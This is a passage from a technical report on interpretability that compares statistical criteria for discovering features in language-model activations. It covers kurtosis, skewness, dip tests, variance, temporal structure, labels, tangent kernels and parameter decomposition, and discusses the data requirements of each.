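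The method works when dρ is far below √N and d is far below N, unless ρ is close to 1/3, where κ is zero. In these conditions "far below" includes factors that grow with the logarithm of N. The first condition means that N must be well above (dρ)², which gives these values (own arithmetic, ignoring constants and logarithms):

| Dimensions d | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 590,000 | 5,900 | 59 |
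| 2,304 | 5.3 million | 53,000 | 530 |
| 4,096 | 16.8 million | 168,000 | 1,700 |

The first condition hardly matters for a feature that is on for 1% of tokens, because N has to be well above d anyway, but a balanced feature requires N well above d². Finding balanced features therefore takes far more data than finding rare ones, even with a method that treats positive and negative κ alike.

Noise further increases the number of tokens, N, that the search needs. Sampling error in M is on the order of d/√N, so N must be well above d²/κ² (my derivation from Mao and Wein's error bound). If noise shrinks κ from −2 to −0.5, the search needs 16 times as many tokens.

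Mao and Wein also give evidence that no similar method can do much better. They prove that when dρ is far above √N, no low-degree polynomial of the data can reliably distinguish a hidden feature from pure noise. This rules out a large class of efficient methods, including any that uses the leading eigenvalue of a matrix built from such polynomials. The proof is for features whose "on" values are Gaussian, but they state that with minor changes it also works for "on" values of fixed size. They conjecture that every efficient method fails in this range if the data contain some noise.

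Together with the simulations of false minima, this suggests that in 768 dimensions, a direction with κ = −1 might have the lowest estimated κ once there are more than about 31,000 tokens, but an efficient search may still need more than half a million tokens to find it.

These thresholds apply to Gaussian noise plus one feature, so they are only a rough guide for real activations. Real activations contain many features, most of them probably heavy-tailed, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. Heavy tails add sampling error to M. They also produce large positive eigenvalues, so a researcher would have to look at the most negative eigenvalue instead of the largest in absolute value. A feature in a known 100-dimensional subspace would be much easier to find, however.

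If the features are independent and there are no more of them than dimensions, each feature's eigenvalue in M equals its own κ (own derivation). Two clean balanced features both have eigenvalue −2, so M identifies the plane they span but not their separate directions. Minimum-kurtosis search can separate them, because an equal blend of the two has κ = −1, compared with −2 for each feature alone.

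### Exact recovery without noise

Another kind of method needs far less data if a feature takes exactly two values and there is no noise along its direction. Mao and Wein describe two later papers, by Diakonikolas and Kane and by Zadik and colleagues, that independently used the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm. This algorithm adds together whole-number multiples of given vectors to produce unusually short vectors. It recovers such a feature from d + 1 samples. When d = 768, that is 769 samples instead of more than half a million.

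The idea is to treat the feature's values as unknown whole numbers. Any d + 1 activations in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … = 0, with coefficients the researcher can calculate. Projecting both sides onto the feature's direction gives

a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … = 0

where each s is +1 or −1, up to a common scale. The coefficients a are real numbers with many digits, so almost no list of small whole numbers satisfies this equation by accident. The algorithm finds the list that does.

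Mao and Wein stress that the method requires values that are discrete or extremely close to discrete, so it does not contradict their conjecture, which concerns noisy data. The method is unlikely to work in a language model, because interference from other features and the limited precision of stored activations would stop the equation from holding (own inference).

### Outliers that hide a light-tailed feature

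One outlier in a million tokens can hide a two-valued feature. If a projection is 50 on that token and ±1 on the rest, κ rises from −2 to about +4.2. If the projection is 50 on the first token of every 1,000-token document, κ is about +508 (own arithmetic). A minimum-kurtosis search would select a direction with no outliers over this one, even if the selected direction were pure noise.

Only some kinds of outlier have this effect. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) distinguishes outlier dimensions from outlier tokens. An outlier dimension has a large, nearly constant value across tokens. It can cause serious problems in SAE training, but subtracting the mean removes it, and it does not affect κ. An outlier token has extreme values that other tokens lack, and these can dominate the fourth moment.

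A single token can affect estimated κ more in higher dimensions. Even in pure Gaussian noise, the direction of the longest activation can have a very high estimated κ. Grozavescu and Girolami measured 88 in 256 dimensions, where the true value was zero. With a million tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the direction of a single typical token would have an estimated κ of about +17, while the formula for false minima gives only about −0.4 (own arithmetic). So noise also produces false maxima, which can be much larger in magnitude than the lowest possible κ.

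One remedy is trimming, which discards tokens beyond a cut-off. In the example with one value of 50, removing that token restores κ to −2. But trimming makes every distribution look lighter-tailed. A Gaussian has κ = −0.17 after removing values more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, and −0.63 with a cut-off of 2 (own arithmetic). The appropriate baseline for a trimmed projection is therefore an equally trimmed Gaussian, not zero. Removing the same tokens for every direction, for example those with unusually long activation vectors, is also safer, because the search then can't lower κ just by changing which tokens it discards.

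A search can also compare two measures of spread, one of them resistant to outliers, instead of using the fourth moment. Alashwali and Kent found that the ratio of variance to resistant spread can then be highest in the direction that separates two equal clusters, where the researcher expects it to be lowest. This happens because some resistant measures centre on one cluster and include only the spread within it, while the variance measures the spread of all the data around the overall mean. Measuring both around the overall mean fixes the problem.

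Row normalisation, which Liu and Han applied before running ICA, scales every activation to the same length, so a token with an unusually long activation loses most of its influence. A token with an activation of ordinary length can still be an outlier if the activation points mostly along one direction. If variance is spread evenly over the d dimensions, its projection onto that direction can reach √d standard deviations, or about 28 when d = 768. One such token in a million would raise the direction's κ from −2 to about −1.4 (own derivation).

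Row normalisation can also create or remove variation in the size of a two-valued feature. If the feature scales with the length of the activation, dividing by length restores its two values. If the feature has a constant size and only the rest of the activation varies, dividing by length makes the feature's size vary. A lognormal spread of about 50% in that size raises κ from −2 to about −0.3 (own arithmetic), so it is worth calculating κ both before and after normalisation.

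### Token counts in language-model studies

The thresholds also affect how we should read the ICA results from language models. Liu and Han used a million activations from each model, which is 1.7 times d² for GPT-2 Small (d = 768) but only 0.19 times d² for Gemma 2 2B (d = 2,304). By the standard of Mao and Wein's model, any efficient search of that sample could have missed even a clean balanced feature in Gemma. The lack of labelled components with negative κ is therefore weaker evidence against such features in Gemma than in GPT-2 (own inference).

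Calculating M on more data, such as hundreds of millions of tokens, should be feasible because it does not require storing any activations. One pass over the text estimates the mean and covariance, and a second removes outlier tokens and averages the terms in the formula.

The literature search for this report did not check whether anyone has run a minimum-kurtosis search or extended infomax on language-model activations. A useful control for such an experiment would be to add an artificial balanced feature to real activations, in a random direction and with a known variance share. If the search can't recover the artificial feature, its failure to find natural ones is only weak evidence that none exist. Repeating the test at several variance shares and sample sizes would replace the theoretical thresholds with measured ones for that model and layer.

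## Criteria that do not use the fourth moment

A minimum-kurtosis search cannot find a yes/no feature that is on for 21.1% of tokens, or a quantity whose values are Gaussian, no matter how much data it has. Finding them requires other information. Some of it is in the histogram of a projection's values, such as the skewness and the number of peaks. The rest is outside the histogram, such as how quickly the projection changes from token to token or how the network's weights affect its output.

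### Skewness

A yes/no feature with firing rate p has skewness

S = (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)).

The skewness of a yes/no feature that is "yes" with probability p is 1.41 at p = 0.211, where κ = 0, and zero only at p = 0.5, where κ is as low as possible. A search based on skewness therefore detects the first feature but misses the second. It would also detect the number of characters since the last line break, which is skewed but has a κ close to zero.

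Reversing a direction reverses the sign of its skewness, so a search for high skewness finds features that are usually on as well as features that are usually off. If the features are independent, a projection of whitened data has skewness a₁³S₁ + a₂³S₂ + …, where Sᵢ is the skewness of feature i and aᵢ is its weight in the projection when each feature is scaled to unit variance. Skewness therefore has a local maximum at one of the two directions of every skewed feature (own derivation).

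Noise also weakens skewness less than it weakens κ. Independent Gaussian noise multiplies skewness by λ^1.5 and κ by λ², where λ is the feature's share of the variance. At λ = 0.1, a feature that is on for 21.1% of tokens has a skewness of 0.045, about 18 standard errors from zero in a million independent tokens. At the same λ, a feature that is on for half of tokens has κ = −0.02, only about 4 standard errors from zero (own arithmetic).

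Skewness misses uniform, circular and Gaussian quantities because they are symmetric. Ranking by skewness also still puts rare features first. The evidence from language models is limited, and consists mainly of the weak correlation between skewness and interpretability that Cunningham and colleagues reported.

The bimodality coefficient, (S² + 1)/(κ + 3), combines skewness S with excess kurtosis κ. It equals 1 for every noise-free yes/no feature, whatever its firing rate, 0.33 for a Gaussian and 0.56 for a uniform variable. But an exponential variable, which has a single peak and a long tail, also scores 0.56 (own arithmetic).

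### Tests for two peaks

Hartigan's dip test measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the data's cumulative distribution (the share of values at or below each point) and that of the closest single-peaked distribution. For a noise-free yes/no feature, the dip is half the share of the rarer value (own derivation). The test therefore ranks balanced features above rare ones, the reverse of their order by κ.

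With noise, the two clusters must be far enough apart to form separate peaks, and a small cluster needs more distance than a large one (own arithmetic, for Gaussian clusters of equal width):

| Share of smaller cluster | Dip without noise | Separation needed for two peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 21.1% | 0.11 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 4.1 |

A coordinate on a circle has a dip of about 0.06 because its values pile up at both ends of the range. The two peaks merge into one when the circle supplies less than about 61% of the projection's variance (own arithmetic). Uniform and Gaussian quantities have a dip of zero.

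The dip is a poor guide for a search because it is zero for every single-peaked projection, so it can't be used to choose which way to move. In whitened data with Gaussian noise, a balanced binary feature shows two peaks only in directions within 45 degrees of the feature's direction (own derivation). A random direction in 768 dimensions is typically about 88 degrees away. The test is more useful for checking directions that another method has found.

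Even then, it can miss a real feature. For example, a truth projection would probably have only one peak at the average accuracy of Burns and colleagues' unsupervised methods.

### Variance

Principal component analysis ranks directions by variance and ignores the shape of the projection, so it can find a Gaussian quantity. It also favours dense features, because a feature that is on half the time adds far more variance than an equally strong rare one.

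Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, used principal components as a baseline in a test on Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model. The test used 1,024 passages from a collection of simple children's stories, 128 for each of eight parts of speech the next word could be. Lin computed the 25 components with the most variance at each of the 18 layers. For each grammatical property of the next word, she chose the best component using half of the passages and tested it on the other half.

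The best components reached an AUC of 0.96 for nouns and 0.93 for verbs, but only 0.72 for determiners and for plural forms. So high-variance directions carry some grammatical information, but Lin needed labels to pick the right component out of 450. Each part of speech accounted for an eighth of the passages, so a noise-free feature for it would have κ of about +3.1 (own arithmetic). The parts of speech therefore do not test how well variance finds light-tailed features.

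Principal components also blend features of similar variance. Suppose two independent features have nearly perpendicular directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.1. If their variances are equal, each component is an equal blend of the two. If one variance is 10% larger, the top component is still about 29 degrees from the stronger feature's direction. The angle doesn't shrink to about 5 degrees until one variance is double the other (own arithmetic).

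Features with little variance are a separate problem. *Spectral independent component analysis with noise modeling for M/EEG source separation* (2020), a paper on recordings of brain activity, warns that reducing the data to its leading principal components may discard important but weak sources.

### Separating features by how fast they change

Shuffling the tokens of a text would not change the value of any criterion so far. But their order also carries information, since the topic of a document changes much more slowly than the part of speech of each word.

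The simplest method that uses order is AMUSE, from 1990. It whitens the data and then calculates the covariance between each activation and the one τ tokens later:

C(τ) = E[x_t x_{t+τ}ᵀ]

If each activation is a mixture of no more sources than dimensions, and the sources are uncorrelated with one another both at the same token and across tokens, then the eigenvectors of C(τ) are the directions of the sources. Each eigenvalue is then the autocorrelation of its source, the correlation between the source's value at one token and its value τ tokens later. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the sources' distributions. Miettinen, Illner and colleagues (2014) point out in *Separation of uncorrelated stationary time series using autocovariance matrices* that it can identify any number of Gaussian sources, whereas ordinary ICA allows only one.

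AMUSE fails if two sources have the same autocorrelation at the chosen lag τ. Second-order blind identification (SOBI), which Belouchrani and colleagues proposed in 1997, therefore uses several lags and searches for the rotation that makes all the lagged covariance matrices as close to diagonal as possible.

Miettinen and colleagues illustrate the methods with three artificial series. In the first, each value depends mostly on the one before. In the second, it depends on the value three steps earlier, and in the third, on the value two steps earlier. At a lag of 1, the second and third series have an autocorrelation of zero, so that lag alone cannot separate them. At a lag of 2, I calculate that the three autocorrelations are about 0.98, 0 and 0.3.

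For a feature in noise that is independent from token to token, the autocorrelation of the projection is λ times the feature's own, so it falls in proportion to λ, while κ falls in proportion to λ². The required sample is also smaller. Sampling error in C(τ) is of order √(d/N), where N is the number of tokens, so finding one slow feature requires N well above d/r², where r is the projection's autocorrelation, compared with d²/κ² for an efficient search based on κ (own derivation, ignoring constants). The sample must also be long enough for the feature to change many times.

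However, text violates some of SOBI's assumptions. *Determining the signal dimension in second order source separation* (2018) notes that SOBI cannot distinguish sources with equal autocovariances at every chosen lag. Many topics and styles last for a whole document, so their autocorrelations would all be close to 1, and SOBI would find the subspace they span but not the individual features (own inference). It would also find the plane of a steadily advancing circular quantity but not a preferred pair of axes within it. *Spectral independent component analysis with noise modeling for M/EEG source separation* notes that choosing the lags is not straightforward.

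A subspace of slow features would still be useful, because a researcher could limit a minimum-kurtosis search to it without assuming that the features have large variance (own inference).

### Slow features in language models

Several recent SAE designs use the same idea, though none implements SOBI. Standard SAEs treat tokens as independent, but *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the activations at the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. Some of this is due to the number of vectors, since 500 random directions in a space as wide as Gemma 2 2B's would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly (own arithmetic). *Priors in Time* also found that autocorrelations vary with position in the text, whereas SOBI assumes they are constant.

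Lubana and colleagues then split the activations into a slow part and a fast part with equal energy, and measured how similar each part was to the codes that different methods produce. (A score of 1 would mean the same pattern of similarities between tokens.)

| Code | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

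The last two rows come from the paper's own method, which predicts part of each activation from earlier tokens and applies a sparse code only to the remainder. The predictable code does not have to be sparse, so it can hold signals present at every token. In stories with clear event boundaries, this code was much more similar for tokens within the same event than for tokens from different events. However, that similarity alone does not show which features distinguish the events.

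In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) kept individual latents but changed how the SAE learns them. They set aside 20% of the latents as "high-level" and added a loss term that encourages these latents to be similar at neighbouring tokens of the same text and different in other texts. On Gemma 2 2B, the high-level latents' largest typical jump between tokens, relative to the change in the activation, was 0.10, compared with 0.15 in a similar SAE without this term. Reconstruction hardly changed, with both SAEs explaining 75% of the variance.

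In a smaller model, replacing the term with a plain penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens lowered probe accuracy by 0.07 for a question's subject and by 0.10 for which question a token came from. Comparing tokens further apart made the latents better at identifying the question but worse at identifying part of speech. As with SOBI, the time scale affects which features the method finds.

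Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training choose a time scale for each latent. A latent keeps a stored state h, which it updates at every token from its new activation a:

h_t = γh_{t−1} + (1 − γ)a_t

Each latent has its own learned coefficient γ. At γ = 0, the latent depends only on the current token. At γ = 0.99, the stored state takes 69 tokens to fall by half, and at the maximum of 0.999 it takes about 690 (own arithmetic). Most latents were fast. A linear probe on the slowest ones predicted the current subject almost as well as a probe on latents selected with subject labels.

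The sparsity limit in this design applies only to new activations, not to stored states. A latent can therefore contribute to the reconstruction of many tokens after a single activation, so representing a persistent signal takes far fewer activations (own inference). But a slow latent with γ = 0.99 takes 69 tokens to complete half of its response to a sudden change of context.

Averaging is another way to isolate slow signals. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes an SAE trained on activations averaged over each turn of a conversation. The SAE's error in reconstructing these averages was 0.097, compared with 0.355 for an SAE trained on single tokens. In one example, a chatbot wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles,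 while the single-token SAE's leading latents concerned only digits and numerical reasoning. Der and colleagues chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast.

Averaging over each turn could also help a search based on κ find light-tailed context features. Suppose a balanced binary feature stays constant for a turn of 100 tokens and supplies 10% of a projection's variance, and the rest is Gaussian noise, independent across tokens. Averaging divides the noise variance by 100, so the feature's share rises from 10% to 92% and κ falls from −0.02 to about −1.7 (own arithmetic). However, averaging also shrinks the sample to one data point per turn. Der and colleagues had about 1.58 million turns in d = 3,584 dimensions, or 0.12 times d², which may be too few for an efficient search.

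A slow feature can have heavy tails. A topic that covers whole documents but appears in only 1% of them changes slowly and has κ of about 95. The results from these SAEs therefore show that slow context can be recovered, but they are only indirect evidence about balanced or continuous features.

### Labels

If a researcher already suspects that a model represents some property, labelled examples avoid most of these difficulties. The simplest method subtracts the average activation of the examples without the property from the average of those with it:

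v = E[x given the property is present] − E[x given it is absent]

A linear probe fits the direction that best predicts the label. For a continuous quantity, the researcher fits a regression instead, and for a circular one, separate regressions for its sine and cosine. None of these methods depends on κ, so they work equally well for Gaussian quantities.

Labels also reduce the amount of data needed. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements in 4,096 dimensions, a minimum-kurtosis search could not distinguish the true–false split from meaningless ones. If the true and false statements form two clusters 4 standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction, the difference of means has a cosine similarity of about 0.70 with the actual direction of separation. The similarity is about 0.44 if the clusters are only 2 standard deviations apart (own derivation for both figures).

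A probe finds only properties that someone has labeled. It may also detect a property correlated with the labeled one, or combine several features into a quantity that the network does not represent separately, such as latitude computed from country features.

### Directions that matter to the weights

All the methods above look at activations. Lin looked instead at how a network's weights affect its outputs, using the empirical neural tangent kernel.

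For a given input, one can calculate how much the output would change if each weight increased slightly. This gives a long list of numbers called a gradient, with one entry per weight. For two inputs, the kernel multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results:

K(x₁, x₂) = Σ (∂f(x₁)/∂W) × (∂f(x₂)/∂W)

where f is the output and the sum runs over all the weights W. The kernel is large if the same weights influence the output in the same way for both inputs, so that a small training step on one would also affect the other. With N inputs, K is an N-by-N table. Each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every input, so it could be a feature of those inputs. In effect, this is principal component analysis of gradients rather than activations (own derivation, apart from centring).

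Lin first tested the kernel on a small network trained to add two whole numbers a and b and return the remainder after division by 29. Earlier work had shown that networks like this represent the numbers with sines and cosines, such as cos(2πka/29) for different whole numbers k. If all inputs are equally common, each of these coordinates has κ = −1.5, so a search for heavy tails would miss them all.

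The kernel had two clearly separated groups of 56 large eigenvalues. Lin measured how much each group's eigenvectors overlapped with the known features. A perfect score for one family of features was 28, and random vectors scored about 1.8. The first group scored 27.54 for the features of a, and the second scored 26.53 for the features of a + b, which the network needs to compute the answer. In a small transformer that solved the same task with only two frequencies, the best-matching groups scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4.

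This is good evidence that an unsupervised criterion can find sub-Gaussian features, but it has two limits. First, the kernel recovers the space spanned by a family of features without separating the individual features, much as principal components blend features of equal variance. Second, the first group of eigenvectors already matched the features of a and b before training, which Lin attributes to the network's architecture and the symmetry of the data. The match with a + b did develop during training, and it grew fastest around the time the network began to solve new examples.

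In Gemma-3-270M, Lin compared the kernel with principal components on the grammar test described earlier. The kernel's best directions had a higher AUC for 13 of the 14 properties. A selection:

| Property of the next word | Principal components | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Verb | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Determiner | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Plural | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Third person | 0.86 | 0.84 |

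The gains are mostly modest, and Lin notes that the model and dataset are small and that the results are only correlational. She did not test whether changing the network along these directions changes its behaviour. The kernel may also assign low ranks to features that have little direct effect on the output scores, such as the latents that affect entropy (own inference).

### Splitting up the weights

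Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for component vectors that add up to it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists the three aims of such methods: the components should sum to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple.

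The first version uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for an input, keeps only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. The stochastic version uses simpler components and learns to predict how important each one is. Early tests used toy networks with known mechanisms, and *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applies the approach to small transformers.

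In principle, parameter decomposition could handle light-tailed features, because it depends on whether a mechanism is in use, not on what value the mechanism produces. A mechanism that computes position would count as a single component even if it were active at every token and its output were uniformly distributed. But parameter decomposition still favors sparsity, since it favors using few components per input. As with the L0 penalty, splitting a frequently used mechanism into several rarer ones that never act together would not increase the average number in use (own inference). Parameter decomposition also assumes that a network's mechanisms add together in its weights, which may not be true.

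### Does sparsity hide the same features?

Sparse autoencoders do not calculate κ, but some of what they leave out overlaps with what a kurtosis search misses. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a theoretical reason. In their simplified model, the activation during reasoning is

h = a v₁ + b g

The first term is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", that often appears in reasoning. The second term represents everything that varies between different ways of writing the same reasoning. It is Gaussian and spread evenly over m other dimensions, with an average squared length of b².

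Ma and colleagues give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each dimension, and apply a penalty α on the sum of the latents' absolute values. The best code then moves every coordinate towards zero by α/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is one large coordinate and loses only a little. The rest consists of many small coordinates, each with a typical size of b/√m, so once m is large enough, nearly all of them fall below the threshold. Ma and colleagues prove that the energy that survives is at most

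b² √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2)/u, where u = α√m/(2b).

For example, when a = b = 1 and α = 0.4, the cue keeps 64% of its energy for any m. The spread-out part keeps 72% if it lies in one dimension, 15% in 25 dimensions and about 1% in 100 (own arithmetic). The paper's appendix extends the argument to SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents.

Every projection of the spread-out part is Gaussian, so a kurtosis search would miss it too. But the theorem concerns variation spread thinly over many dimensions, not light tails. A balanced binary feature concentrated along one direction would survive just as well as the cue (own inference), which fits the finding that SAEs learn some dense latents. Ma and colleagues call their model intentionally simplified and describe its value as motivational, since it does not describe how an SAE learns its dictionary.

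Their experiments are consistent with the theory. In 22 combinations of models, layers and datasets, they selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text. In each combination, 45% to 90% of these latents also activated when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. For the rest, a language model wrote counterexamples, and no latent passed all the tests for representing reasoning itself. But the selection may have favoured word detectors, because it used each latent's highest activation in a text, which favours latents with a few sharp peaks over those that are moderately active throughout (own inference).

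*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2025) argues that the usual practice of studying only the strongest activations misses information at intermediate levels. In its experiments, retraining networks with examples that had mid-range output values reduced their reliance on misleading correlations in benchmark datasets.

### Comparing the criteria

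The table below gives my assessment of which features each criterion could find, given independent features, enough data and little noise. "Dense" means active on most tokens with varying strength. Parameter decomposition is left out because it returns parts of the weights rather than directions.

| Criterion | Balanced binary | On for about 21% | Uniform | Circular | Gaussian | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
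| Lowest κ, for comparison | Yes | No | Yes | Plane only | No | If light-tailed |
| Skewness | No | Yes | No | No | No | If lopsided |
| Dip test | Yes | Yes | No | Weakly | No | If two-peaked |
| Variance | If its variance is distinct | If its variance is distinct | If its variance is distinct | Plane only | If its variance is distinct | Often, but blended |
| Change over time | If its speed is distinct | If its speed is distinct | If its speed is distinct | Plane only | If its speed is distinct | If its speed is distinct |
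| Labels | If named | If named | If named | If named | If named | If named |
| Tangent kernel | If it affects the output | If it affects the output | If it affects the output | As a group, in toy networks | If it affects the output | If it affects the output |
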